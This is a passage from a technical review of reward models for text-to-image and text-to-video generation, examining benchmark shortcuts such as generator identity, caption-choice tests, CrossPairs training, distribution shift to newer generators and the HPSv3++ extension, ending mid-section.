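| Generator | In VideoReward's training data | Wins, people | Wins, VideoReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | Yes | 64.6% | 70.9% |
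| Sora | No | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| HunyuanVideo | No | 47.6% | 41.1% |
| CogVideo | Yes | 28.1% | 40.9% |

VideoReward overrates both familiar generators and underrates both new ones. Its figure for CogVideo is closer to that generator's win rate in VideoGen-RewardBench, 44.8%, than to the rate at which people chose it in VBench-2.0. A partly learned, fixed bias for or against each generator would produce this pattern. However, Li and colleagues calculate that the pattern would arise by chance one time in eight, and VideoGen-RewardBench does not include the Kling version used in VBench-2.0.

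A reward model can rank generators correctly and still misjudge many individual comparisons. In the same table, VideoReward puts the four generators in the same order as people do, which gives a rank correlation of 1, but its pair accuracy on the full set of VBench-2.0 comparisons is only 56.3%.

### Why the shortcut is useless for selection and training

Suppose people prefer generator A to generator B in 80% of pairs. A scorer that can only recognise A's style, and always favours it, is 80% accurate on A-against-B pairs but no better than chance, at 50%, on pairs of outputs from A alone. Another scorer ignores style, judges the content of each output and is 70% accurate on both kinds of pair. A benchmark made only of A-against-B pairs ranks the style-based scorer higher, even though only the content-based scorer helps someone choose the better of two outputs from A.

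Selection and training normally compare outputs from the same generator. In best-of-n selection, all the candidates come from one generator. In Li and colleagues' training runs, the generator made eight clips for each prompt, and the method compared each clip's score with the others' scores. Any bonus the reward model gives for the generator's identity is the same for all eight clips, so it cancels out.

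The share of within-generator pairs in a benchmark therefore matters a great deal. With the mix in MMRB2, the style detector would get

$$0.426 \times 80\% + 0.574 \times 50\% \approx 63\%$$

instead of 80%, and the second scorer would overtake it. In practice the names would help even less, because the generators in MMRB2 are closer in quality. The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) gives win rates from 36.8% for FLUX to 60.4% for GPT-Image-1.

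Hu and colleagues report that the five best image judges are all less accurate on pairs from the same generator than on pairs from different generators. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy is 70.4% on same-generator pairs and 79.7% on the others, while Qwen3-VL-32B's is 59.1% and 71.0%. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to finer differences between outputs of the same model, which is plausible and doesn't require the judges to be using a shortcut. The lower figures are the relevant ones for best-of-n selection, because it chooses among outputs of the same model.

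### Better tests

Researchers could learn more from existing benchmarks by reporting accuracy separately on upsets, the pairs in which the usually weaker generator won. In the example above, the style detector gets every upset wrong. A scorer that judged the clips themselves might get most upsets right with the same 80% overall accuracy.

A benchmark also needs generators that the reward model was not trained on, with new ones added regularly. VideoGen-RewardBench was an update, made because most clips in GenAI-Bench last about two seconds and have low resolution. *RewardVerse* (2026) still used VideoGen-RewardBench as an external test in September 2026. That paper separates visual quality, which its reward model was trained on, from text alignment, which it was not. Separating generators in the same way would test for the identity shortcut.

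Testing a reward model on clips from new generators does not show which properties affect its scores, because two independently generated clips differ in many ways at once. Li and colleagues therefore changed one property of a clip, such as the order of its frames, and kept the rest as similar as they could. They also created pairs by giving the same prompt to a smaller generator. On one set of these smaller-generator pairs, the nine reward models rank in the same order as on GenAI-Bench, which suggests that GenAI-Bench mainly measures how well a reward model distinguishes a strong generator's clips from a weak one's.

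The most direct test is to let the scorer choose outputs and then examine what it chose. Hu and colleagues had seven VLM judges select the best of eight outputs in knockout tournaments, and measured the winners with separate benchmarks for each task. Judges with higher accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 selected better outputs, with a correlation above 0.8 for every task and generator. When GPT-5 chose the outputs, FLUX's score rose from 73% to 79% on a test of complex prompts (a different benchmark also named GenAI-Bench). This is good evidence that Multimodal RewardBench 2 measures something useful, although seven VLMs of very different general ability would probably rank in a similar order on many tests.

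With VideoScore2, He and colleagues found smaller benefits. Using it to choose the best of five clips raised the average of five automatic quality measures by 0.2 to 1.5 points across six video generators. They had picked weaker generators to make the effect visible. For one of them, AnimateDiff, the average rose but the aesthetic score fell slightly.

A reward model with lower benchmark accuracy can also be more useful for training a generator. Li and colleagues trained a reward model, IsoVRM-Q2, entirely on their artificially altered clips and weaker-generator pairs, without human preference labels. It scores about two points below VideoReward on both VideoGen-RewardBench and GenAI-Bench. Yet when they used each model to train the same video generator, raters preferred the IsoVRM-Q2 result in 56.2% of 240 judgments. This is the opposite of what the benchmark scores would predict, though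 the lead is small and could be partly luck, since the judgments cover only 80 prompts, each judged three times.

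## Whether reward models check the picture against the prompt

As Li and colleagues did with their altered clips, Su and colleagues change one thing at a time, in this case the text. They keep a picture $x$ fixed and score it with two descriptions, a correct one ($c_w$) and an incorrect one ($c_l$). The reward model succeeds if the picture scores higher with the correct description. In Bradley-Terry terms, its predicted preference is

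$$P(c_w \succ c_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,c_w) - r(x,c_l)\big)$$

The picture's own appeal cannot decide the outcome, because both scores are for the same picture.

### One picture, two descriptions

The pictures and answers come from existing tests of visual understanding. *Winoground* (2022) pairs captions that contain the same words in a different order. In one pair, the first caption describes someone talking on the phone angrily while another person sits happily, and the second reverses the moods. WhatsUp tests an object's position in the frame or relative to another object. CV-Count and CountBench test counting. SugarCrepe has wrong captions that add, replace or swap objects and attributes. The last column below gives ordinary pair accuracy on ImageReward's test set.

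| Scorer | Winoground | WhatsUp | CV-Count | CountBench | SugarCrepe, swap | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.4% | 48.9% | 57.8% | 82.6% | 71.9% | 57.1% |
| PickScore | 54.6% | 50.6% | 52.8% | 73.8% | 64.9% | 61.6% |
| HPSv2 | 54.2% | 50.0% | 56.2% | 79.9% | 67.0% | 65.7% |
| HPSv3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 62.7% | 87.2% | 72.1% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted | 83.4% | 97.0% | 70.5% | 85.9% | 95.7% | 56.6% |

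PickScore and HPSv2 do no better than chance at judging positions, and barely better than chance on Winoground. If a prompt asks for a cup to the left of a plate, their scores probably carry almost no information about which side the cup is on. They do respond to which objects are present. When the wrong SugarCrepe caption adds an object that is not in the picture, HPSv2 scores the correct caption higher 91.9% of the time. HPSv3 is much better at positions, but with added objects it is right only 79.9% of the time, less often than plain CLIP (89.9%).

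### Whether choosing a caption is a fair test

In selection and training, developers use reward models to compare pictures for the same prompt, so the arbitrary prompt offsets $b(c)$ cancel. They do not cancel in the caption test, which compares captions for the same picture. Suppose a reward model ranks pictures perfectly under any single prompt, but its offset is 2 points higher for "three dogs" than for "four dogs". It could give a picture of four dogs a higher score with the caption "three dogs", and so fail the test even though it is excellent for selection.

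Winoground can test this because each item has two pictures and two captions. Its text score is the share of items in which the scorer picks the right caption for both pictures, and its image score is the share in which it picks the right picture for both captions. Random guessing gets 25% on either. The image score compares two pictures under the same caption, so any offset tied to the caption cancels. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reports both scores. Its method, VQAScore, uses the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the picture shows the caption, with no preference training.

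| Scorer | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| VQAScore | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| ImageReward | 42.8% | 15.3% |
| CLIP | 27.8% | 11.5% |
| PickScore | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| HPSv2 | 11.5% | 7.8% |

All three reward models do worse at choosing the right picture for a caption, which is the task that matters for selection, than at choosing the right caption for a picture, and their image scores are below chance. A scorer can fall below chance without systematically preferring the wrong picture. If it always gives the same picture the higher score, whatever the caption, it gets half of the single choices right but never both in an item, so its image score is zero. The low image scores therefore suggest that something about the pictures themselves often outweighs the difference between the captions. Preference training cannot be the only cause, since CLIP has the same problem.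 HPSv2's very low text score suggests that it also has large prompt offsets, so the objection to the caption test is partly valid for that model.

Winoground has only 400 items, and *BiVLC* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis that found only 171 of them test composition. Others depend on skills such as spotting a small, out-of-focus object. *BiVLC* introduces a larger two-way test of 2,933 items, made by generating a picture for each wrong SugarCrepe caption. CLIP chose the right caption for both pictures in 75.8% of items, but the right picture for both captions in only 52.4%. People scored 90.4% and 93.0%. One picture in each item is a photograph and the other is generated, which may lower CLIP's score for choosing pictures. Even so, choosing captions seems easier than choosing pictures for models of this kind.

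Reward models do better on ordinary generated pictures. In *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report accuracies on the part of MJ-Bench where labels mark which picture follows the prompt better. Excluding ties, PickScore gets 64.6%, ImageReward 64.7% and GPT-4o 62.5%. An aesthetic predictor that receives no prompt gets 52.7%, so PickScore and ImageReward must be using the prompt to some extent.

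PickScore and HPSv2 do worse when prompts involve comparison, counting or logic. On the compositional prompts of *GenAI-Bench* (2024; not the benchmark built from GenAI Arena votes), PickScore agrees with human ratings of alignment on 56.2% of pairs and HPSv2 on 49.6%. The caption test may exaggerate some models' failures, but the tests with two pictures give little reason to trust these older models to judge how a scene is arranged.

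### What preference training removes

HPSv3 was trained from Qwen2-VL-7B, according to Ma and colleagues and the training configuration published by MizzenAI, the company behind HPSv3. Su and colleagues instead present the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the base model. HPSv3 is about 10 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on human preferences (66.8% against 56.6%) but 16.5 points less accurate on Winoground (66.9% against 83.4%). Some of the Winoground gap may come from differences between the two generations of Qwen rather than from preference training.

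Su and colleagues got cleaner evidence by training a model themselves. They added a scoring head to Qwen3-2B, a VLM with two billion parameters, and trained it on ImageReward's preference pairs. Accuracy on human preferences rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, while average accuracy over eight caption tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. The largest drop was 18 points, on WhatsUp. With a different VLM, SmolVLM2, the caption average fell from 76.1% to 69.4%. Preference training therefore does reduce accuracy on caption tests, though by less than the comparison with HPSv3 suggests.

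Su and colleagues call this forgetting, but they also read out the score differently before and after training. For the untrained VLM they use the probability of "Yes", which already depends on whether a caption is true. For the trained model they use a new scoring head, trained only to compare pictures under the same prompt, which leaves the score offsets between prompts unfixed. The network might still contain the knowledge while the head fails to use it. Early checkpoints did worse on the caption tests than later ones, which fits this explanation well. A randomly initialised head should be at its worst at the start of training, when gradual forgetting should have done the least damage.

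Another result suggests that the shared layers also lost some ability. When the team added ordinary visual questions to the training, which the network answered in words rather than through the scoring head, the head's average on the caption tests rose from 78.4% to 82.2%. Asking the preference-trained network the same questions in words would help separate the two causes.

### How appeal can replace reading the prompt

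Su and colleagues explain the loss by splitting the score into two parts:

$$r(x,c) = a(x) + m(x,c)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the picture's average score over all prompts, which represents its general appeal, and $m(x,c)$ is whatever remains, including the match with this prompt. For an ordinary preference pair, the score gap is

$$\big[a(x_w) - a(x_l)\big] + \big[m(x_w,c) - m(x_l,c)\big]$$

The loss depends only on each picture's total score. Two pictures made from one prompt usually differ in style, faults and content, so the model can learn to score the chosen picture higher through appeal alone. If appeal already puts that picture 3 points ahead, the predicted probability that it is chosen is 95%, and the correction from this pair is only 0.05. The model then learns almost nothing from the pair about matching text to pictures, even if the annotator chose by carefully checking the prompt.

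On some datasets, an image's appeal alone can predict people's choices well. Ma and colleagues tested an aesthetic predictor that never receives the prompt, and it predicted 76.8% of the choices in HPSv2's test set. CLIP, which does receive the prompt, predicted 65.1%. The aesthetic predictor got only 57.4% on ImageReward's test set, so either appeal is less predictive there or this predictor is worse at measuring the kind of appeal that matters there. Ma and colleagues also found that the predictor strongly favours oil paintings, so a better model of appeal would presumably score higher on both test sets.

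More data of the same kind won't necessarily help. HPSv3's training set is more than ten times as large as ImageReward's, but its preference pairs also fail to separate an image's visual appeal from its content.

### Why gentler training did not solve it

If preference training damages the VLM, changing the VLM less might help. Low-rank tuning freezes the original weights and learns only a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. Su and colleagues tried corrections of rank 8 and rank 2, and training the last four layers instead of the last nine. All three preserved slightly more visual understanding but lost some preference accuracy, and their visual understanding remained far below the original VLM's. These methods limit how far the weights can move, but the loss still rewards appeal as much as before.

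They then tried weight merging, which averages the weights of the original and the trained network:

$$\phi_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{trained}}$$

In other settings, such averages have kept old abilities alongside new ones. Here, preference accuracy was highest at $\lambda=1$, where the trained model is used without merging. Visual understanding was worse than a straight line between the two endpoints would predict, and was especially poor when the merged network was close to the original. One likely reason is that the scoring head always came from the trained model, so at small $\lambda$ it received features it had not been trained on.

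Fine-tuning the probability of "Yes" preserved accuracy on the caption tests better. Accuracy stayed near its original level at first and then fell slowly, but this method fits human preferences less well than a scoring head does.

Developers can also skip preference training entirely. *PromptEcho* (2026) scores a picture by the likelihood that an unmodified VLM assigns to the words of the prompt, given the picture. This score is continuous, whereas a VLM asked for a rating often gives the same number to every picture made from one prompt. But an unmodified VLM has learned little about taste. In the tests by Su and colleagues, VQAScore averages 79.2% on the caption tests but predicts only 56.8% of human preferences. Rubric questions are another way to check adherence separately from taste.

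### CrossPairs

Su and colleagues' own solution is to train on the same kind of pair that they use for testing. A CrossPair consists of one picture with a correct and an incorrect description. The team makes them from existing datasets whose answers are already known, so it needs no new pictures or human labels. It turns each answer into a correct description and then changes one thing:

- for rendered scenes of coloured shapes, it swaps attributes between two objects;
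- for photographs with a stated spatial relation, it reverses the relation, such as left to right;
- for counting questions, it adds or subtracts one;
- for pairs of captions that differ only in which object has which colour, it uses the other caption.

Training minimises the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with the two descriptions in place of the two pictures. Both scores contain the same $a(x)$, so appeal cancels and only $m(x,c_w) - m(x,c_l)$ remains. The final mixture has 37,444 CrossPairs and 119,765 ordinary preference pairs from ImageReward. The results for Qwen3-2B are:

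| Version | Human preference | Average of caption tests | Winoground | WhatsUp | CV-Relation | CV-Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompted | 55.3% | 85.4% | 75.9% | 91.2% | 87.3% | 60.4% |
| Preference pairs only | 66.3% | 78.4% | 66.8% | 73.2% | 78.9% | 59.0% |
| With CrossPairs | 66.3% | 85.3% | 71.6% | 92.2% | 74.5% | 71.7% |

The average returns to its original level with no loss of preference accuracy, but the model's individual skills differ from the original VLM's. It counts better, which offsets a loss of almost 13 points on CV-Relation, a test of spatial relations in photographs. CrossPairs lowered the CV-Relation score more than preference pairs alone did, although many CrossPairs are about spatial relations. Which skills return seems to depend on the details of the added data.

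About half of the improvement from 78.4% to 85.3% comes from the added data rather than the pairing. The version trained on the same sources through ordinary visual questions reached 82.2%. Its preference accuracy was 65.2%, a point lower than with CrossPairs.

CrossPairs allow a shortcut of their own. They remove the picture's appeal from the comparison but leave in the prompt offset $b(c)$, so a model can reduce its loss without using the picture, by learning which descriptions tend to be wrong. Miranda and colleagues describe this problem in two older caption tests built by fixed rules, on which models that saw only the text beat the best models that also saw the pictures. Length can also reveal which caption is wrong. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), the captions altered by shuffling and dropping sentences are only 69% as long as the correct ones. Swapping a colour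 or changing a number avoids that clue.

The best evidence that CrossPairs taught the model more than a text shortcut comes from MJ-Bench. There the model chooses between two pictures generated for the same prompt, so any offset due to the text cancels. Adding CrossPairs raised overall accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0%. Accuracy rose from 66.1% to 75.0% on counting, and from 61.5% to 68.4% on actions, which none of the altered descriptions covered.

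*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* also includes picture pairs that are closer to actual use. The method changes one detail of a prompt and renders both versions with the same generator and random seed. If the generator draws the change correctly, the two pictures should be similar in appeal and differ mainly in that detail.

Su and colleagues measured the practical benefit on GenEval, which combines prompts that specify objects, colours, counts and positions with software that checks the results. They report average gains of 4.0% in selecting the best of 50 pictures and 5.5% in RL post-training. The 4.0% is roughly their model's lead over the average of seven other scorers. Its lead over the next-best scorer is smaller, at 64.5% against 62.4% with the generator SD-Turbo and 78.1% against 75.7% with FLUX.1-Schnell. The same model trained without CrossPairs was only slightly worse at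 selection, and not in every case, so CrossPairs account for only part of that lead.

CrossPairs made a much larger difference in training. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the reward model that lacked CrossPairs lowered its GenEval accuracy from about 46% to 39% between iterations 10 and 50, while training with the CrossPairs version raised it to 61.5%. Both trained generators had an automatic aesthetic score of 6.42. The team generated pictures in only ten steps and without classifier-free guidance, which gives a weak starting point, so a well-tuned generator might gain less.

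GenEval's checking software is also unreliable for newer pictures. In *EPIC* (2026), a paper on a different method for following complex prompts, GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had marked as failures and judged 190 of them correct. The same software scored all the reward models, so its errors may largely cancel when the models are compared. I still put more weight on the large difference in training than on a two-point lead in selection.

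### Detail that the prompt does not mention

A score that does compare the picture with the prompt can still get the comparison wrong. Most short prompts leave almost everything open. Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025), argue that CLIP-style scores mark a picture down for filling in what the prompt left out. They divide the information in a picture $v$ into the part it shares with the text $t$ and the rest:

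$$I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v \mid t), \qquad \text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}$$

Suppose the text contains 10 units of information. A plain picture that shares 8 of them and adds 2 of its own scores $8/\sqrt{10 \times 10} = 0.80$. A more detailed picture that shares 9 but adds 16 scores $9/\sqrt{10 \times 25} \approx 0.57$, even though it shows more of what the prompt asked for. The formula is only an analogy, since CLIP does not calculate these quantities, but its prediction is easy to test.

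Ba and colleagues had a language model add detail to short prompts, then generated pictures from both versions with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. The pictures from the detailed prompts had a lower average CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches text (0.326 against 0.340), but a higher aesthetic score (6.78 against 6.56). They also scored lower on three reward models trained on human preferences. ImageReward fell from 0.955 to 0.914, while PickScore and HPSv2 barely changed (22.03 to 22.01, and 0.277 to 0.276).

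One proposed remedy is the ICT ("image-contained-text") score, which measures how much of the prompt the picture contains and deducts nothing for extra content. Its training labels use the CLIP score up to a threshold and treat everything above that as a full match. A second model, HP, scores the picture without the prompt, and the combined score is the product of the two.

The combined score reaches 88.8% accuracy on Ba and colleagues' test set, compared with 79.0% for PickScore, but this is weak evidence about human preference. Each test item has two pictures from Pick-a-Pic, with a user's choice between them, and a third made from an expanded prompt, which the researchers rank first by rule. The combined score gets 100% on comparisons with the third picture, but so would a model that only detected which picture came from the expanded prompt. On the users' real choices, the combined score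 gets 66.4%, well below PickScore's 74.8%.

The tests with generators are more convincing. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with ICT raised its GenEval score slightly, from 0.69 to 0.71, whereas training with PickScore lowered it to 0.66. In a study with 300 prompts, ten annotators judged both how well a picture expressed the prompt and how appealing it was. They preferred the ICT-trained generator to the original in 56.2% of comparisons, and the HP-trained generator to the original in 70.9%, although HP measures only appeal and never receives the prompt.

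CrossPairs do not address this penalty, because both descriptions in a pair leave out the same details of the picture. Penalising extra detail is not always a mistake, though. Someone who types "a red apple" may welcome a wooden table and morning light, or may need a plain apple to cut out for a label.

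## Whether scores carry over to newer generators

Developers train a reward model on pictures that particular generators made at a particular time, then use it to score other pictures. Researchers call the difference between the training pictures and the scored pictures a distribution shift. It usually comes from a new generator, whose pictures look better than the training pictures and have different faults. It also occurs when developers train a reward model on real photographs and then score generated pictures with it. The shift can grow during RL post-training, because the generator's pictures change from step to step while the reward model normally stays fixed. A reward model can score pictures accurately under one of these shifts and poorly under another.

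### More generators in the training data

For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues took pictures from 16 generators, ranging from GLIDE to FLUX.1-dev and Midjourney. They also added 57,759 real photographs, the top tenth of each category by an automatic aesthetic score, to mark the upper end of the quality range. To find out how much the new dataset (HPDv3) mattered, they trained the same network on each older dataset alone. The columns give pair accuracy on four test sets:

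| Training data | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPSv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward only | 65.5% | 64.4% | 80.5% | 63.4% |
| Pick-a-Pic only | 61.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| HPSv2 only | 62.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% | 66.6% |
| Full mixture (HPSv3) | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

Models trained on an older dataset do best on that dataset's own test set, and none gets above 67% on HPDv3. A larger network alone doesn't help. When trained only on Pick-a-Pic, it does slightly worse on HPDv3 than PickScore (65.6%), a much smaller CLIP model trained on choices from the same source. New data alone don't help much either, since CLIP still scored poorly after training on them.

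HPSv3's 76.9% accuracy on the HPDv3 test set mostly measures how well it judges new pictures from generators already in its training data. Only two generators in that test set, CogView4 and PixArt-Σ, are missing from the training data, and they contribute 400 pictures each. Ma and colleagues call HPSv3 robust because its accuracy drops by only 8.5 points from the HPSv2 test set to HPDv3, compared with 14.2 points for PickScore. But HPSv3 was trained on pairs from all four sources of test data, so none of these tests is really new to it.

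*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) gives a better idea of what happens with unfamiliar ones. It compares accuracy on HPDv3 with accuracy on MMRB2, which has pictures from newer generators:

| Scorer | HPDv3 | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 60.2% |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 76.6% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted | 67.2% | 57.6% |

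HPSv3 is level with Gemini 3.1 Pro on HPDv3 but 15 points behind it on MMRB2. Newer generators probably explain only part of that gap. Qwen3-VL-8B, which had no preference training here, also loses almost 10 points on MMRB2, so the benchmark's pairs may be harder for models of this size. Most of the pairs also compare two outputs from the same generator.

*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) complicates this explanation, because it reports that Qwen3-VL-8B gets 60.4% on HPSv3's data and 59.4% on MMRB2, a drop of only one percentage point. Different samples or instructions could explain why the two papers' results differ. In both papers, the stronger prompted models lose little or nothing on MMRB2.

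### Training a judge to give convincing reasons

Developers can also change how the reward model learns. In *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write out its reasons before choosing a picture. The model produces ten answers for each pair of pictures, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. They trained it on a random 16% of HPSv2's pairs, all from older generators, and tested it on votes about pictures from newer ones, including FLUX and DALL·E 3.

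The team noticed that the model's written reasons often did not support its choice. They therefore gave the reasons, without the final answer, to an unmodified VLM, the "listener", and recorded the probability $p$ that it assigned to the picture people preferred. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + 0.5\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] + 0.5\cdot\max(0,\;p-0.5)$$

where $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the answer has the required layout. A correct answer earns an extra 0.2 if its reasons bring the listener to $p=0.9$, and nothing extra if they leave it undecided.

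The listener raised accuracy only from 67.2% to 67.4% on ImageReward's test set, which has older pictures, but from 72% to 76% on 5,139 pairs of newer pictures. The margin of error on each of the newer-picture figures is about 1.2 points. Two training methods can therefore score about the same on older pictures even when one is more accurate on newer ones.

The real benefit of the listener may be slightly smaller. The model trained without it got 73% when the researchers replaced its reasons with the sentence "I have finished thinking", so its reasons did not help. The listener-trained model fell from 76% to 70% without its reasons. The fairest comparison is probably between each model's better score, 76% against 73%. The test pairs were also the ones on which voters agreed most, which makes them easier than MMRB2's.

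Gambashidze and colleagues found a much worse result when they trained a model to predict ImageReward's ratings directly. It gave most of the newer pictures the highest rating and chose between them almost at random. This makes sense because the rating scale has a fixed maximum, which the best pictures in the old data already receive.

### When scores bunch together

Scores with no fixed maximum can also bunch together. For example, HPSv2 gives the same average score to Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1-dev, three generators newer than its training data.

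*HPSv3++*, a June 2026 extension of HPSv3, concludes that a narrow spread in a reward model's scores indicates unfamiliar pictures. It measures spread as the standard deviation of the scores for several pictures made from one prompt. As a generator went through RL post-training, HPSv3's spread fell from 1.07 to 0.82. In a separate test, HPSv3's spread was 2.79 for Qwen-Image, which was absent from its training data, and 3.53 for the familiar Stable Diffusion 1.5. After further training on pairs from Qwen-Image, the spread for Qwen-Image doubled to 5.63, while the spread for Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose only to 3.65.

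That is plausible, but the pictures may also differ less from one another. The team notes that a generator's pictures become more alike during RL post-training, and even a perfect judge would then give them closer scores. Qwen-Image's pictures may also vary less in quality than those of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which sometimes produces complete failures. Two generators are too few to rule out this explanation.

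The doubling of the spread in scores after further training is better evidence, because it concerns the same generator. But a wider spread does not necessarily mean the scores are more accurate, since the new labels came from especially clear pairs, and the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the scores of such pairs further apart.

The spread of a reward model's scores is still a useful warning sign, since measuring it requires no human labels. If pictures from a new generator all get similar scores, developers can ask people to compare some of them. If people see clear differences, the reward model is failing to capture those differences.

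### Why spread matters in training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can still train a language model slowly if it gives likely outputs nearly equal scores. If $V$ is the average variance of the scores at the start of training, the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$. A fall in the standard deviation from 1.07 to 0.82 would therefore raise this lower bound by only about 19%.

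Many image generators are trained with a method that takes a group of pictures for one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each picture's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The division cancels out any uniform narrowing of the scores' spread, but it also enlarges errors. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes how nearly equal scores for similar pictures turn into large training signals based mostly on noise.

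If a reward model's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, those errors account for 22% of the variance when the scores' total standard deviation is 1.07, and 37% when it is 0.82. Doubling every score would double the total standard deviation but leave both percentages unchanged, because the errors would double too. The reward model gives a better signal only if the real differences between pictures grow faster than the errors.

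Razin and colleagues also point out that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the generator's outputs during training differ from those in the benchmark. This applies especially late in RL post-training, when the generator may produce images unlike any in the reward model's test set.

### How HPSv3++ tries to keep up

HPSv3++ first collected human preferences on images from a current generator, Qwen-Image, which made six images for each of about 185,000 English and Chinese prompts. Annotators chose the best and worst of the six, once for text-following and once for aesthetics. After filtering, 212,000 within-generator pairs remained (the HPDv3++ dataset). Many of the prompts ask for sports scenes or images containing written text, where current generators still make visible mistakes.

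Training on new pairs can erase what a network learned from old ones. To limit this, the team started from a version of HPSv3 built on a newer VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, and used gradient projection. At every step they compute two gradients, which describe how the network's weights should change: $g_{\text{new}}$ from the new pairs and $g_{\text{old}}$ from pairs in HPDv3. If the two agree, meaning that their inner product is positive, training uses $g_{\text{new}}$ as it is. Otherwise it removes the part that conflicts with the old pairs:

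$$g = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{old}}}{\lVert g_{\text{old}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{old}}$$

For example, if $g_{\text{new}}=(-1,2)$ and $g_{\text{old}}=(1,0)$, the result is $(0,2)$. The network keeps the part of the update that doesn't affect the old pairs and drops the part that would make it worse on them.

In a second stage, the score also depends on the generator and on how far its training has progressed:

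$$r(x, c \mid k, s)$$

Here $k$ is an estimate of the generator's capability, which a small network infers from the pictures. The developer supplies $s$, which runs from 0 at the start of RL post-training to 1 at the end. Both values rescale and shift features inside the scoring head.

This stage uses about 54,000 groups of pictures without human labels, taken from four generators and from several points during RL post-training. One loss term rewards a wider spread of scores within each group, and another ranks pictures from different generators against each other. The team alternates these groups with the labelled aesthetics pairs to keep the scores close to human choices.

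### Testing the gains

On paper the improvement is large. HPSv3++ reaches 86.7% on HPDv3, up 9.8 points from HPSv3, and 76.3% on GenAI-Bench, up 5.5 points. The results by stage show where most of the gain appeared:

| Version | HPDv3 | HPDv3++, aesthetics | HPDv3++, text-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3 on Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After training on the new pairs | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
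| After the second stage | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

The new human labels did not improve accuracy on HPDv3. The whole gain came in the second stage, which ranks generators against each other and estimates their capability. HPDv3's generated pairs compare pictures from different generators, so some of the gain could come from the generator-identity shortcut.

Some evidence suggests this is not the full explanation. When the team first trained the capability network to recognise generators and then froze it, accuracy on HPDv3 reached only 77.8%. Text-following accuracy also rose by 8.3 points in the second stage, on pairs that all come from Qwen-Image. That gain is hard to explain, because the second stage used no text-following labels and kept the VLM frozen. The paper names HPDv3 as the labelled data for this stage in one caption, but the aesthetics part of HPDv3++ elsewhere. If the caption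 is right, extra training on HPDv3 would explain part of the jump.

The new test set favours HPSv3, which helped filter its labels. The filter discarded a label only when HPSv3 and Qwen3-VL-32B both disagreed with it, so it removed only pairs that HPSv3 got wrong and raised HPSv3's accuracy on the rest. The cleaning removed a third of the text-following labels and 47,000 of the 164,000 aesthetics labels. If the filter caused all these losses, HPSv3 agreed with only about 48% of the original text-following labels and 53% of the aesthetics ones. The true figures must be higher, because the team also removed duplicates and poor prompts. The filter may also explain why HPSv3 does better on this test set than the version with the newer VLM, which wasn't used in the filtering.

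Either HPSv3 transfers badly to Qwen-Image, or many of the discarded labels were wrong. Either way, HPSv3++ would agree with an annotator less often than its 88.1% on the filtered pairs suggests. The pairs are also easier than ordinary ones, because each contains the picture an annotator thought best and the one they thought worst.

Tests from other sources show smaller gains. On the part of MJ-Bench that tests prompt adherence, HPSv3++ gets 69.8% and HPSv3 gets 69.0%, although their text-following results on the new test set differ by almost 15 points. On the older test sets, HPSv3++ gets 66.0% on ImageReward and 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic, both slightly below HPSv3. Its 5.5-point gain on GenAI-Bench is substantial, but that test uses older pictures, so the gain isn't evidence about newer generators. A result on MMRB2 would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report one.

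The wider spread is even weaker evidence, because the loss directly trains the model to produce it. The target is a spread $1+0.4s$ times as wide as before the second stage, where $s$ reaches 1 at the end of RL post-training. When the team changed $s$ from 0 to 1 on the same pictures, the spread for SDXL rose from 1.24 to 1.60, and the ratio for both SDXL and Qwen-Image ended near 1.4, although the reward model had learned nothing more about those pictures. In another experiment, accuracy on HPDv3 stayed at about 77.5% over 3,000 steps of training only to widen the spread.

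During RL post-training, the spread of HPSv3++ scores rose from 1.23 to 2.67, while the spread of HPSv3 scores fell. The team increased $s$ from 0.3 to 1 in their training runs, but under the loss's target, that change should widen the spread by only a quarter. The rest of the increase may reflect real differences between the pictures or larger errors in the scores.

Training actual generators is a better test. The team trained three generators for 500 steps with each reward model and measured how well they followed prompts on GenEval:

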